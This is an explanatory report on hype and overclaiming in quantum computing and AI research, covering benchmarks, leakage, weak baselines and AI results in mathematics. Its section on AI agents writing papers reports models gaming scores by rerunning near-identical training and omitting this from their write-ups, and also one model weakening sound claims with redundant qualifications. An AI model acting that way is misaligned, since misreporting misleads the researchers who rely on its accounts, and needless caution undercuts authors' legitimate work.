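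All the participants worked in the United Arab Emirates, 22 of the 24 were men, and the researchers began recruiting among their own contacts. The researchers also told participants that hype includes simplifying science, so some of the hype participants admitted to may have been harmless simplification.

Tara Roberson, a social scientist who works with quantum physicists, takes a kinder view of hype. In The Quantum Insider's *The Good, The Bad and The Inevitable* (2021), she calls it "inevitable" in new fields because visions of the future guide research and attract money. The six instructors would partly agree, since all said that media attention brought students to their courses. But some then had to spend time correcting what the students had read, such as the idea that a quantum computer magically follows every path at once. Roberson makes a good case for having expectations, but that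 doesn't mean anyone needs to promise results by next year that they expect to take ten years.

### Talks, newspapers and interviews

In a study described by Löffler and colleagues, Meinsma and colleagues analysed 501 TEDx talks on quantum science and technology. The speakers tended to stress benefits over risks, and only 4% gave a balanced view of both. A quarter of the talks about the newer quantum technologies presented them as spooky or enigmatic, which may discourage people from joining the discussion. But a talk, like a news story about CRISPR, can be accurate without giving benefits and risks equal time.

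Löffler and colleagues interviewed 12 people who influence the field without a degree in it: policymakers, funders, journalists, ethicists and employees of quantum companies. They found 12 instances of hype, 8 of alarmism and 87 of nuance. Many declined to predict the future. One doubted that quantum technology would match the digital revolution, and compared it to a new vacuum cleaner attachment that reaches awkward corners. Another, who worked at a quantum company, compared the field to a flea circus, where the audience applauds a jump that nobody has seen.

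The setting may affect hype more than the speaker's training does, so the interviews don't show that non-experts hype less than experts. The interviewers asked people to talk as they would to a colleague, and nobody had anything to promote. The physicists in the focus groups were also more cautious among colleagues.

The team also applied Karami and Cramer's coding scheme to the interviews.

| Use cases | Most-cited papers | Interviews with non-experts |
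|---|---|---|
| Unspecific | 86 (57%) | 49 (56%) |
| Rather specific | 53 (35%) | 16 (18%) |
| Specific | 13 (9%) | 23 (26%) |

The non-experts made specific statements more often. Such statements are easier to check, but they are not necessarily right. One non-expert looked forward to immediate blood test results, which counted as a specific use case. The same person expected a quantum internet to be "a faster internet", although researchers want one mainly for secure communication and for linking quantum computers.

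### Google and the 10,000 years

In October 2019 Google announced that its Sycamore processor had reached "quantum supremacy", meaning it had done something no classical computer could do in a reasonable time. The processor applied a random series of operations to 53 qubits and then measured them, which gives a string of 53 zeros and ones. Some strings are more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with the right probabilities. Google chose this task because it is hard for classical computers, though it has little practical use.

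Google's quantum processor, Sycamore, produced a million strings in 200 seconds. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) recounts Google's estimate that Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer, would need 10,000 years for the same task. That would make Sycamore about 1.6 billion times faster.

Google's team measured the 200 seconds but estimated the 10,000 years. According to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), it made the estimate by running parts of the simulation on Summit and on its own computers and extrapolating. The estimate allowed for the errors of Sycamore, whose fidelity was only about 0.2%. This means roughly that one run in 500 was free of errors and the rest produced noise. A classical computer only has to match that fidelity. If a perfect simulation takes an amount of computation *C*, one with fidelity *F* takes about *F* × *C*, so matching Sycamore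 takes about 1/500 of the computation.

The extrapolation could not account for a better method. Within days, researchers at IBM argued that Summit could finish in two and a half days if it stored intermediate results on its hard disks, though they did not run the simulation. In 2021 a Chinese team with a new supercomputer cut the time to about five minutes. *Leapfrogging Sycamore* (2024) notes that earlier simulations still did worse than Sycamore on speed, energy use and the independence of their samples. Its own simulation used 1,432 graphics processors, produced independent samples of higher quality, and was seven times faster than Sycamore.

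Google's experiment was therefore a real achievement, but its comparison with classical computers was poor. Sycamore probably did have an advantage in 2019, since no classical computer beat it outright for nearly five years, but the advantage was far smaller than 1.6 billion to one. Google could fairly have claimed that the task "would take 10,000 years with the best method we know", though a critic could still have asked why the estimate ignored Summit's disks. Anyone who claims to beat classical computers has to name the strongest classical rival, and preferably invite its owners to compete.

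Google's paper predicted that classical simulations would come to need less computing power, but that larger quantum processors would continue to outperform them. Google has since repeated the task on larger and more accurate processors, and a simulation of the 53-qubit experiment doesn't refute those later results.

### Microsoft's topological qubits

Microsoft is trying to build a different kind of qubit, using Majorana zero modes. These are states that should appear in pairs, one at each end of a tiny superconducting wire. A qubit made from them would spread its information over both ends, so a disturbance at one end should not destroy it. A computer might then need far fewer spare qubits to correct errors. But researchers must first show that they have made these states, and ordinary states in an imperfect wire can give very similar signals.

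In 2018 a team at Delft University of Technology, working with Microsoft, published what looked like strong evidence of Majorana particles in *Nature*. Two other physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, obtained more of the data and found that measurements left out of the paper did not fit its conclusion. The team retracted the paper in March 2021 and apologised for a lack of scientific rigour. Experts who reviewed the case for the university found no sign of fraud and thought the researchers had probably been caught up in the excitement.

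In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, a chip it described as the first quantum processor powered by topological qubits, the kind that Majorana modes would make possible. The company said the design could eventually fit a million qubits on one chip. A paper that *Nature* published the same day reported only a quick way to measure whether the number of electrons in a wire is even or odd. A computer based on Majorana modes would need this measurement, but the measurement can also work on ordinary states. *Nature*'s editors pointed out in the published review file that the results were not evidence of Majorana modes.

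The physicist Jay Sau told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was where one would "cross over from the realm of science to advertising", as Mind Matters (2025) reports. According to the same article, *Nature*'s own news story also covered physicists' doubts, but few other major outlets did. Microsoft replied that the paper described older work and that the company had made progress since. Its researchers showed newer measurements at a physics conference in March 2025, but many physicists there were not convinced.

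The announcement ran together several claims that need separate evidence:

- The device can measure whether the number of electrons is even or odd.
- The states in the wire are Majorana modes.
- The device works as a qubit, so researchers can put it into a chosen state, change that state and read it out.
- Many such qubits can work together on one chip.

The *Nature* paper supported the first of these. A good component is worth reporting, but it is not a processor, just as the scores of 18 stroke patients did not prove that a treatment worked. The doubts don't show that Microsoft is wrong. The retraction is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it isn't evidence against the new chip, because the retracted paper concerned different devices. Microsoft could make a much stronger case by showing that protection against errors improves rapidly as the wires get longer, as theory predicts.

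### How many qubits would it take to break RSA?

The third claim is a forecast about a machine nobody has built. Because qubits make errors, engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), breaking RSA would take at most a few thousand logical qubits, but building them would take at least several hundred thousand physical qubits and perhaps millions. Most estimates are for RSA-2048, in which the number to factor is 2,048 bits long.

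In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2048-bit RSA integer in eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) reduced the number of qubits to less than a million, with a run time of less than a week. Both estimates assume that the qubits sit on a square grid and interact only with their neighbours, that one operation in a thousand fails, and that each round of error correction takes a microsecond. The reduction therefore came from better methods, some of them other people's.

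His count is easy to follow. The design has 1,280 logical qubits that mostly sit idle, and a dense form of storage needs 430 physical qubits for each. Another 131 are in active use and need 1,352 each. A workspace for the calculation takes up 170,352 more:

1,280 × 430 + 131 × 1,352 + 170,352 = 897,864

Gidney rounded this up to a million in case the storage worked less well than he hoped. He also rounded up the time, reporting "less than a week". One run takes about 12 hours and the algorithm needs about nine runs, so the total is roughly five days, allowing for failed runs. Both roundings make the result look slightly weaker.

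The 2025 design needs 20 times fewer qubits than the 2019 one, but it isn't 20 times easier, because the calculation takes about 15 times as long. Multiplying qubits by days gives 6.7 million qubit-days for the 2019 design and about 4.5 million for the 2025 one, a reduction of only a third. The number of qubits was still the more important figure to reduce, because it determines how large a machine someone has to build.

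The estimates have kept improving. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, Sharma and Lau (2026) found a way for several parts of the calculation to share a table lookup. Using Gidney's model of the hardware, they estimate 2.7 days with just under a million qubits, or 16 hours with 3.2 million. For a like-for-like comparison, which Google's 10,000-year estimate lacked, they put Gidney's settings through their own timing model and got 3.1 days. They therefore reported a gain of about 14%, rather than the larger gain they would have shown by comparing 2.7 days with his published week.

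Other recent estimates are much lower, but they assume different machines.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Time | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Square grid, 0.1% error rate |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same |
| Sharma and Lau, 2026, smaller design | 997,000 | 2.7 days | Same |
| Sharma and Lau, 2026, fastest design | 3.2 million | 16 hours | Same |
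| Pinnacle design, 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Each qubit connects to ten others, some far away |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) | About 23,000 | 3.1 days | A special type of qubit that never flips between 0 and 1 by mistake |

The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell from 20 million to 23,000 in seven years, but a headline saying so would be misleading because the estimates are based on different hardware assumptions. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) therefore compare only estimates with similar assumptions. They think a larger machine with simple connections may well be easier to build than a Pinnacle machine. Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions. The estimates below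 100,000 qubits don't contradict him because they use different assumptions.

Time matters as well. Cain and colleagues gave a 2026 paper a title announcing that Shor's algorithm is possible with "as few as 10,000" atomic qubits. When Sharma and Lau modelled two compact processors from that work, the best existing methods needed about 25 years on one and 110 years on the other to break an RSA-2048 key. (Cain and colleagues also have a faster design, which would take 97 days.)

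The error rate may be the most important assumption. Error correction works only if the error rate is below a certain threshold, and close to that threshold each logical qubit needs many more physical ones. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) replaces the usual single error rate with the range that experiments on superconducting qubits have measured. The median requirement for RSA-2048 is then 4.6 times the usual figure, and the 90% range spans a factor of about forty. Babbush and colleagues regard an error rate of 0.1% as consistent with a scaled-up version of processors that Google has already demonstrated. Whether a machine with hundreds of thousands of qubits could keep to that rate depends on engineering, not on better algorithms.

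The progress is still real. The methods improved a great deal while the assumptions stayed fixed, in a field that people often accuse of hype. Anyone who said in 2019 that RSA was safe until someone built 20 million qubits made the same mistake as Google did with its 10,000-year estimate. Both figures were based on the best method then known, and both fell when people found better ones. The qubit figure made quantum computers look less threatening than they were, while Google's made them look more powerful.

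Babbush and colleagues worry that people who overestimate what a quantum attack requires may put off replacing vulnerable systems, and that unsupported warnings could damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin and many other systems, and they calculate that fewer than half a million superconducting qubits could break one of its 256-bit keys in minutes.

They kept the details secret so as not to help attackers. Readers would normally have had to take their word for the result, so they published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing why. A program checked that their secret circuit gave correct answers on 9,000 random inputs, and anyone can verify that the check took place. The proof covers the size of the circuit but not the hardware, so the half-million figure still depends on the assumed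 error rate. Three months later, an independent team openly published a design with similar resource requirements, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*.

Gidney also separates his forecast from his advice. He agrees with a draft US government plan to phase out vulnerable encryption after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. He does not expect a quantum computer large enough to break this encryption by 2030, but he would prefer that security not depend on slow progress.

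## How often do AI papers claim more than they show?

Google's 10,000-year estimate failed because it compared a new machine with a poor version of the old one. AI researchers make such comparisons constantly, since much of their work consists of showing that a new method beats earlier ones. They can claim too much in several ways:

- comparing the method with a weak rival
- letting information from the test data leak into training, so that the system has in effect seen the answers
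- treating a benchmark score as proof of a broad ability, such as reasoning
- reporting an average that hides mixed results
- using human terms, such as "reading comprehension", for narrow behaviour

Researchers have counted some of these faults, but only in particular fields or on particular leaderboards (public rankings of AI systems by benchmark score). Neither these counts nor the overstatement scores from James and colleagues give a single rate for all AI papers.

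### Three tests of "state of the art"

Researchers usually call a method state of the art if it has the best average score on a benchmark. In *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, Oh (2026) searched for the phrase in the abstracts of papers accepted at six major AI conferences. The share of abstracts containing it fell from 33% of 8,600 in 2021 to 29% of about 20,600 in 2025, but the number containing it doubled. Some of these abstracts don't claim a state-of-the-art result, because the search also counted sentences about how "state-of-the-art models" fail.

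Oh argues that readers expect more of such a method than a high average score. They may expect its lead to be large enough to matter, to appear on most tasks, and not to depend on a few of them. To test whether one model's lead over another meets these expectations, Oh subtracts the score of the model with the lower average from the other model's score on each task.

- The effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It has to be above 0.2.
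- The win rate is the share of tasks on which the leading model does better. It has to be above 60%.
- The breakdown point is the smallest share of tasks whose removal would cost the model its lead. It has to be above 20%.

Suppose two models take a benchmark with five tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
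| Model B | 60 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 68.8 |
| Difference | +35 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +6.2 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 16.1, which gives an effect size of 6.2/16.1, or about 0.39, so A passes the first test. But it fails the second because it wins only one of the five tasks. It also fails the third, which requires a breakdown point above 20%. Removing task 1, which is 20% of the tasks, would leave A with an average of 70 and B with 71.

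A's developers could fairly say that A has the highest average score, but not that it is better at most tasks. Someone who expects to need all five tasks equally would probably still choose A, because it is far ahead on one and barely behind on the others.

Oh applied the tests to ten leaderboards as they stood in 2025, comparing every pair of the top 20 models on each leaderboard (or of all 14 models on the time-series leaderboards).

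| Leaderboard | What it ranks | Tasks | Pairs failing effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Language models | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| LiveBench | Language models | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| Open VLM | Models that read images and text | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% |
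| VBench | Video generators | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
| TabArena, binary | Yes-or-no predictions from tables | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| TabArena, multiclass | Sorting table rows into categories | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| TabArena, regression | Predicting numbers from tables | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Time-series forecasts | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
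| TSFM-Bench, squared error | The same forecasts | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| All 1,702 pairs | | | 26% | 38% | 47% | 52% |

In just over half of the comparisons, the model with the better average failed at least one test. Language models failed less often than this, and forecasting models failed most often. The last two leaderboards use the same models and data, but one squares the errors, which gives large misses more weight, so a few bad forecasts can decide its ranking.

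Oh compared models on leaderboards and did not check what anyone had written about them, so the 52% does not measure how many published claims are overstated. Many of the pairs are also far apart in the ranking, whereas a paper announcing a new method usually has to beat the previous leader. Pairs ranked close together seem to fail more often. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs in the top 10 failed a test, compared with 20% of pairs in the top 60. The best model there led the second by less than a tenth of a percent.

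### Are the thresholds too strict?

The thresholds are lenient if a model wins and loses by similar margins. Suppose it wins 60 of 100 tasks by one point each and loses the other 40 by one point each. Its win rate is 60%, removing 20 of its wins leaves a tie, and its effect size is about 0.2. In this simple case, all three tests require about the same thing, which is winning slightly more than six tasks in ten. That is a low standard for a method that supposedly beats all others, and Oh cites earlier researchers who recommended 75%.

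Oh also lowered the required win rate to 50%. The share of pairs failing at least one test then fell only from 52% to 49%, and ranged from 35% to 75% across the leaderboards. Oh overstates this result, writing that the rates stay above 50% on all ten benchmarks even under the most lenient threshold, although four of them were already below 50% at the original threshold.

The breakdown point is the most debatable test and the one models failed most often. It removes the leader's best tasks first, so it can fail a model whose lead comes from a real strength. A model that is excellent at programming and average at everything else might deserve first place. Oh replies that the tests are meant to reveal such patterns, not to disqualify models.

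Whether a "state of the art" claim is accurate also depends on what readers think it means. If they take it to mean "highest average on this benchmark", the claim is accurate even when the model fails every test. Oh assumes that readers expect more, which is plausible for journalists and customers but less so for other AI researchers, and Oh didn't ask any of them.

Adding tasks would not make the failures disappear. When Oh used only 7 of the 57 subjects in HELM MMLU, 30% of pairs failed, compared with 39% for the full set. This is expected, because a model that is better at 55% of subjects will win about 55% of them however many are tested. Adding tasks does make it clearer whether a small lead is real. A standard significance test found a difference in 75% of pairs on HELM MMLU but in only 7% on the multiclass part of TabArena, which has eight datasets.

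### Weak rivals

The best count of weak comparisons comes from physics. Engineers use partial differential equations to describe, for example, how air flows over a wing. Solving these equations can take a lot of computing time, so many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) looked for every paper up to April 2023 that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard method on equations related to fluids. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 reported that the network was faster.

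They judged that 60 of these 76 papers (79%) had used a weak baseline, meaning a comparison method that was slower than it needed to be. Some authors had picked an inefficient standard method. Others had compared a rough answer from their network with a very precise answer from the standard program. That is unfair because the standard program can also give a rough answer much faster, possibly a thousand times faster.

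McGreivy and Hakim redid ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and machine learning did worse than the baseline in seven. In one, a network went from 24 times faster than the baseline to 10 times slower. In another, a reported thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold, which would still be a very good result. McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers about fairly simple problems, so machine learning might do better in a random sample or on harder equations.

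They also found that researchers often leave out unfavourable comparisons. "Physics-informed" neural networks, another way to solve these equations, are known to be much slower than standard methods. Of 60 randomly chosen papers about them, only 5 mentioned their relative speed in the abstract, and only 7 mentioned it anywhere in the paper. By comparison, 61 of the 76 papers that reported outperforming a standard method mentioned relative speed in the abstract. Authors who never promised speed may have seen no reason to bring it up, but a reader choosing a method would want to know.

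AI researchers have similar trouble when they compare language models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues retested small models that other teams had trained to reason better about mathematics. One popular test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than three percentage points. Language models also choose their words partly at random, and when the team ran the same model repeatedly, its scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points. Using different computers changed the result by up to 8%.

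For one family of small models, all the improvements from recent reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for correct answers, were within the range of scores that the original model reached by chance. Models trained on worked examples instead held up better. These results concern small open models and don't show that reinforcement learning fails in the largest systems. But a single run on 30 questions is poor evidence for a gain of a few points, and the researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs.

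### Answers that leak into the test

Leakage can produce an impressive result even when a method is compared with a strong rival. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together had found leakage in 294 papers. Most of these papers were by scientists using machine learning in their own fields, such as medicine, rather than by AI researchers presenting new methods.

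In the simplest form of leakage, researchers test a model on the data they trained it on. Other forms are harder to notice. One study predicted which patients had high blood pressure from data that included who was taking drugs for it. Another made claims about new patients, but some of its test images came from patients who also had images in the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan also count unrepresentative test data as leakage, as in a study of autism that left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

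They examined civil war prediction in detail. Political scientists had published several papers in leading journals reporting that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four papers that made this comparison had leakage. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the training data contained information about the test data. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression.

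By May 2024, the list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The total rises whenever someone reviews another field, so this growth doesn't mean that leakage became more common. The share of affected papers in each review ranged from 18 of 122 in one area of brain imaging to 156 of 171 in law. Reviewers probably look where they already suspect a problem, so these shares may not be typical. But most reviewers read only the papers, and leakage is often visible only in the code, so they may also have missed some. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 *Nature* paper on cancer that researchers had cited more than 600 times before anyone found the error.

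The problem is harder to rule out with language models, because they are trained on so much text that it may include the test questions. LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions every month to try to prevent this.

### Human words for test scores

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticizes four habits of machine-learning researchers: presenting speculation as explanation, not identifying which change produced an improvement, adding mathematics to impress readers, and using words that suggest too much. Lipton and Steinhardt gave examples of each habit, some from their own papers, but did not count how often it occurred. They also described the idea that these habits were becoming more common as speculation.

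Their example of "reading comprehension" does include numbers. Researchers had given this name to a test with questions about news articles. A later study found that 73% of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2% required several. The rest were ambiguous or contained errors. A good score was therefore weak evidence of the ability the name suggested. Thais made the same point about MMLU.

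Another example was a program that reached "dermatologist-level" accuracy at classifying skin cancer from photographs. The program was accurate only on images like those it had learned from, while a dermatologist also has to deal with unfamiliar situations. A fair description would have been "as accurate as dermatologists on these photographs".

These criticisms were right about the evidence in 2018, but they don't settle what AI can do now. Current language models can discuss almost any text, so saying that they comprehend what they read is much less of an exaggeration. The evidence for this covers far more kinds of tasks than the old news test did.

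Researchers can also make AI look weaker than it is. *Position: On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) criticises studies that drew conclusions about the limits of language models from base models. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been further trained to follow instructions or reason correctly. Its mistakes may show only that it was continuing the text rather than working towards a correct answer. Generalising from base models to language models as a whole is therefore a kind of underclaiming, similar to choosing a weak rival for a comparison.

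### When AI agents write the paper

AI systems now carry out research themselves and write up the results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way to train language models and gave each one 3,000 hours on AI chips. Epoch AI then compared their methods with SDPO, a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

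Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, its gain was 15% of SDPO's.

Both models had raised their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the kind of random variation that Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also explained their methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or that much of the idea already existed. Owen and Bye note that little of this was directly untrue, which makes the overclaiming hard to detect without checking the experiments.

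Two newer models, whose training data probably included SDPO, did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the best score with a method derived from part of SDPO, but did not credit it.

This evidence comes from a single task and a handful of write-ups, so it can't show how often AI agents overstate their results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness on two other research questions. The agents did all the engineering in six days without help, but the scientists whose unpublished work had supplied the questions rejected both resulting papers. One reason was the agents' poor judgement about what was good enough to publish.

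Models can also make other people's work sound too weak. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise them so that they would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra retracted about 8% of the original claims and weakened another 38%. The other models retracted at most 1%. When the researchers asked only for polishing, the models added no unsupported caution.

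Two PhD students then compared a selection of Astra's changes with the full papers. Both judged 20 of the changed claims to be overstated or contradicted by the evidence, and they agreed that Astra was right to change all 20. But of 60 qualifications that Astra and two other models had added, both students judged 36 redundant and only 16 warranted. In one case, a paper had used readability scores to confirm that some summaries were simpler than others, but Astra wrote that the evidence did not establish this.

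Liao and colleagues mostly chose claims that Astra had retracted, so the study doesn't show how often the original authors had overclaimed. But it suggests that a model can help authors find overstated claims if they check its objections against their own data. AI reviewers may not help much with this, because they lowered their overall scores by 0.8 points out of 10 when the researchers removed the added qualifications, even though most of the ones the students had checked were redundant.

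### Checklists and better tests

Several groups have proposed checklists. In *REFORMS* (2023), 19 researchers from different fields agreed on 32 questions for anyone who uses machine learning in science. Kapoor and Narayanan had already designed a form with 21 questions about leakage. They believe it would have revealed the error in all four civil war papers, but they made that judgement in hindsight. Authors could also fill in the form wrongly, and reviewers would need the code to find out.

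AI conferences have also adopted checklists, but Oh argues that these mainly address whether others can repeat an experiment, not whether the results justify the claims. Oh wants authors to report on submission forms how robust their results are, and reviewers to check that the wording matches the statistics. An author might then write "ranks first on this benchmark" and add how many tasks the method scored highest on. This would take almost no extra work, since authors already have the scores.

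Oh's evidence that such rules work is an analogy with medicine, where the CONSORT checklist sets out what researchers should report about a clinical trial. The analogy supports only modest hopes, because although CONSORT was well established by 2006, more than half of that year's disappointing trials in Boutron's study still had spin in the conclusions of their abstracts. The checklist may have made the spin easier to detect, because readers could find the primary outcome and compare it with the conclusion.

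Changing the tests may do more than asking authors to be careful. Some leaderboards now include margins of error, and those on FEV-Bench show that the top models' scores are often too close to tell the models apart. McGreivy and Hakim suggest that journals accept papers based on the research plan, before the results are known, so that authors are not penalised for reporting a failure. They also recommend challenges such as CASP, in which teams predict the shapes of proteins. Standard methods could not solve that problem, so teams could not make their results look better by comparing them with a weakened version of a standard method, and the organisers could check every prediction against the protein's real shape.

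## Has progress in AI been overstated or underestimated?

Most people hear about AI from companies, critics and forecasters, who often make claims far broader than any single paper could support. Optimistic and pessimistic claims can be judged the same way, by comparing each with the evidence that existed when it was made and then, separately, with what happened.

The cases below come mostly from mathematics, where it is unusually easy to establish what happened. They are well known, not randomly sampled, so counting the verdicts would not show how often AI progress is overstated or underestimated. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Lean is a language for writing machine-checked proofs.

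| Date | Claim | Evidence at the time | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI is "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium Prize Problems | No AI had solved a famous open problem | A mathematician working with AI solved one 17 months later | Fair description, failed forecast |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems | It had found existing solutions | OpenAI staff apologised | Overstated |
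| November 2025 | 60% chance that AI helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | AI had reached gold-medal standard in a school olympiad | It happened within about a year | Defensible, but probably too slow |
| May 2026 | An AI model disproved the unit distance conjecture | A counterexample that mathematicians could check | They improved on it within weeks | Supported |
| Before September 2026 | 4% chance of a score of 90% or more on FrontierMath Tier 4 in 2026 | The best score in July 2025 was about 5% | 97.6% in September 2026 | Too low |
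| September 2026 | The summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked | True of some results at most | Much bigger results followed | Too broad |
| October 2026 | AI fully solved 63% of a set of 372 open problems | Complete Lean proofs for 42% of the set | 3 proofs withdrawn and 14 repaired within days | Largely supported |
| November 2026 | A mathematician and an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis | A Lean proof | The Lean community verified it | Supported |
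| December 2026 | AI found weaknesses in cryptography now in use | None that the public could see | A British agency confirmed the finding | Credible, severity unknown |

### Ten problems that somebody had already solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke reported that GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, had identified ten that were "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

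On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers that he had missed. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Demis Hassabis, who runs the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, called it "embarrassing". The post disappeared and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised, according to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*

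This was clearly an overstatement, whatever Weil believed, because the papers GPT-5 had found were evidence against it. But it was also wrong to conclude that GPT-5 had done nothing of value. Bloom thought the model's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough".

Seven months later, an internal OpenAI model did settle an important Erdős problem, though that does not make the 2025 post any more accurate. The unit distance problem, posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than Erdős had thought possible. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model.

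*Erdős problems in the AI era*, a website that tracks Bloom's database, lists 576 of 1,221 problems (47.2%) as resolved, up from 35.5% in its first snapshot. It doesn't record who solved them, and it dates solutions by when the database was updated. Some of the increase may come from people finding solutions in old papers, as GPT-5 did.

### From hundreds of problems to the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. It supplied complete Lean proofs for 42%, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research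 mathematics.

The model fully solved roughly 6% of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given it. "AI solves hundreds of open problems" and "AI fails on nine open problems in ten" are both accurate headlines. The total solved matters more to a mathematician who can use Lean to discard wrong proofs, while the failure rate matters to someone who wants to know whether the model will solve a particular problem.

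One of the papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The spacing depends on where a certain function equals zero. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at each edge, which narrows farther up or down the strip. The new paper ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. This implies that the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most about *x*^(7/8). The full hypothesis would lower that limit to about *x*^(1/2). If *x* is 10^16, the two limits are roughly 10^14 and 10^8.

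*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library have verified the proof.

This result also weakens a reasonable suspicion about the earlier ones, that companies were announcing whichever famous problems suited AI. Zvi quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the sign of a dangerously capable AI. In that respect it is somewhat like the primary outcome of a clinical trial. But it tests the ability to find proofs, and is much weaker evidence of whether AI can run a company or treat a patient.

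AI has helped resolve many open problems in mathematics. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025. Of the top 300, 95 were resolved in 2026, 88 by AI systems or people working with them and seven by people alone. These figures don't separate the AI's work from that of its human partners. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that the Clay Institute has not decided who should get the Riemann prize, because its rules predate AI.

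*Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), a blog post by Techno | Phil | oSoph that quotes the second count, both overstates and understates AI's progress. It states that humans have produced only 95 mathematical proofs since 2000, when mathematicians publish thousands every year. It also treats the Riemann proof as unconfirmed because nobody has read its tens of thousands of pages, although the Lean check had already settled whether it was correct.

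### What forecasters expected

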